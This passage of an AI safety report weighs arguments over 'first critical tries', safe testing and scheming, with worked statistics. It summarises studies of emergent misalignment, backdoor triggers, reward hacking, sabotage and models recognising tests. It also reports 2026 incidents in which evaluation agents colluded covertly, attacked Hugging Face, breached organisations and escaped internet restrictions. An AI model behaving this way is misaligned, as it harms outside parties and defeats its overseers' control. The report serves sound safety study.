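3. Many useful tests are unavailable. Nobody can yet observe how a system would behave after someone has cured cancer, and tasks that last for months are too slow for much training. A more capable system also finds dangerous options in more places, which leaves fewer tests that are safe to run.
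4. The system may work against its developers, for example by behaving well until it has a real opportunity to take power. Carlsmith calls this scheming.
5. Developers understand little of how a neural network reaches its decisions.

Carlsmith considers scheming the hardest to deal with. If developers train a system until their detector finds no scheming, they may end up with one that hides it better. This is less likely if they use the detector only to check finished versions, for the same reason that a held-out test is better evidence than a score on the training data. They could also test the system with a fake opportunity to take power, but a system more intelligent than its testers might recognise that it is fake.

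He also gives reasons for hope. The system needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will meet. Developers can run far more experiments on an AI system than psychologists can on a person, and they can practise predicting how it will behave in situations left out of its training. Suppose they train a system not to press a button that would give it extra computing power, but never test it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could leave fans of several other teams out of the training and check whether the system still doesn't press the button when it deals with those fans. If it doesn't, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, provided the system isn't trying to mislead its developers.

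Carlsmith recommends making a system more capable only while all its options are safe, then testing it again before giving it dangerous ones. He compares this to trusting a kind person with your money, rather than trusting them just after they have taken a drug that transforms their intelligence. Each generation of AI could also help to check the next, so the move from roughly human ability to something far beyond it would not have to happen in one step. He still worries that the move from safe to dangerous situations will differ from every shift that anyone can study safely, because real power may change a system's behaviour in ways that harmless changes do not.

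### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that people must align a dangerously powerful AI system on the "first critical try", because a bad enough failure would kill everyone. He doesn't claim that the problem is impossible given a century and unlimited retries. But he expects the first critical try to depend on immature methods, like the fragile mathematical function that neural networks relied on for decades before researchers adopted a simpler one that worked better.

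Christiano replied that year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that there will be a critical try, but argues that researchers can learn about alignment from experiments and failures before it. They can study small-scale versions of the problem, including systems that deceive their developers. Sam Marks, commenting on the essay, added that AI systems may attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct it. Christiano worries more about institutions. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures may not force them to solve it in time.

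Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) objects that such replies miss his point. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He accepts, as he did in his 2022 list, that people learn from earlier systems, but he doubts that they will learn enough and gives three historical examples.

Engineers had planned for remote repairs to the Viking 1 lander. In 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, they sent it new software to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections.

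NASA lost contact with another spacecraft, Mars Observer, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve during its 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier missions to learn from and understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce those 11 months.

Yudkowsky uses France's defeat in 1940 to answer people who point out that many individual mistakes with AI would be survivable. France had drawn on the lessons of the First World War to build the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. German forces then came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible. France could survive the loss of any single skirmish, but it had only one chance to win the war.

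These examples show that careful people with relevant experience can fail at a first attempt, but not how often they do. Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and its plan worked. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that taking a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People therefore need a separate reason to think failure is likely, and for Carlsmith an important one is that AI systems might actively conceal their motives.

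The Viking example is a more specific warning for anyone who relies on catching mistakes afterwards. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy of this kind, in which developers would give top priority to building and testing safeguards that let them change course if they have built a misaligned model. The strategy could work even if the first attempt to align a model fails, but it depends on the safeguards surviving whatever goes wrong.

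Carlsmith also asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He defines one by the first moment when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried, and he distinguishes four cases.

| Who could take over | What a disaster would require | Prospects of avoiding this situation |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single system |
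| Several systems working together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several systems acting separately within a short time | All of them seek power at about the same time, for instance during a war | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough |
| Several systems acting separately over a long time | All of them seek power at some point in that time | Better than over a short time, because people can deal with each attempt before the next |

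A developer can therefore reduce the number of critical tries, as well as improve the chance of passing each one. The invoice company reduced the number on a small scale when it capped the agent's payments.

### How much worse could behaviour be when it matters?

Both sides accept that safe tests are informative and that some failures would be final, but they disagree about how much more likely a failure is in dangerous conditions than in safe ones. Suppose a system completes 3,000 safe trials without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate in those conditions is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If failure is 100 times as likely in dangerous conditions, the upper limit there is 10%.

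| Failure in dangerous conditions is… | Limit after 3,000 clean safe trials | Clean safe trials needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| as likely | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 10 times as likely | 1% | 30,000 |
| 100 times as likely | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 times as likely | 100% | 3 million |

If nobody can put a limit on this multiplier, no number of safe trials is enough. The number of dangerous occasions matters too. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 occasions is 63%.

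Yudkowsky expects the stakes to be far higher in real use than in testing. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, an AI system that reasons correctly will be able to tell whether it is strong enough to win against humans.

Christiano sees no reason for such a jump, because developers can keep training a system while its intelligence gradually increases. Suppose each of ten increases in capability doubles the failure rate. Without repairs, failure becomes 1,024 times as likely. If the developers test the system and bring the rate back down after every increase, they face only one doubling at a time. This works only while they can detect and survive the failures. Yudkowsky thinks that at some point the next increase will make the system able to kill everyone, and that the developers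 can't measure that doubling of the failure rate beforehand.

Developers could use held-out groups like Carlsmith's to estimate the multiplier. Suppose they try 20 different shifts from one safe setting to another, and failure becomes at most five times as likely in any of them. If the shift to dangerous conditions were like a random draw from the same collection, there would be only a 1 in 21 chance that it was worse than all 20. With a multiplier of five, the limit after 3,000 clean trials would be about 0.5%.

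Yudkowsky would reject the premise that the dangerous shift is a random draw. It differs from the 20 tested shifts in being dangerous, and the system may be able to detect that. Testing 200 safe shifts instead of 20 wouldn't answer this objection. Reliably reading the system's reasoning might, and so might testing it with a fake opportunity to cause harm that it couldn't distinguish from a real one.

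### Does trained behaviour carry over?

Some experiments have measured how a system's behaviour changes between settings, though at much lower stakes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. In some of them, for example, the trained model said that AI should enslave humans.

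Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the question. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

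This broad change can be easy to reverse once somebody notices it. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But good behaviour doesn't always spread as widely as bad. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting sabotage. After safety training on ordinary conversations, it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. More varied safety training worked better.

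Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a test as more test-like than a real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Training reduced their rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a range of situations that the training had not covered. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased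 this reasoning about tests, and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

That is a direct reason to expect a multiplier above 1, but it doesn't support any particular figure, let alone 100 or 1,000. These models could not have taken over anything, and a model that behaves better when observed is not necessarily planning to seize power when unobserved.

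### When the test itself does harm

Several trials in 2026 were unsafe, though this report has so far assumed that trials are safe. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. An independent investigation by METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents' behaviour seemed directed mainly at working out how the evaluation scored them.

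The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and then moved to contain them. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

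On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The Press Trust of India reported that, in September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

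These incidents support Christiano and Marks in one respect, because the failures were survivable and the companies changed their practices afterwards. They also support Yudkowsky's warning about safeguards, because the developers had intended the tests to be contained and the containment was one of the things that failed. The September incident came after OpenAI had responded to the one in July.

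A team should therefore work out ρk for a test as well as for a release. For the invoice company's payment agent, a trial on a copy of the accounts puts no money at risk if the copy has no connection to the bank. If someone leaves the live connection in place, the trial can make real payments until someone notices, and there may be no daily review because everyone believes the money isn't real. The company can ask the bank to block the test account before the trial starts, and have someone watch for attempted payments during the trial.
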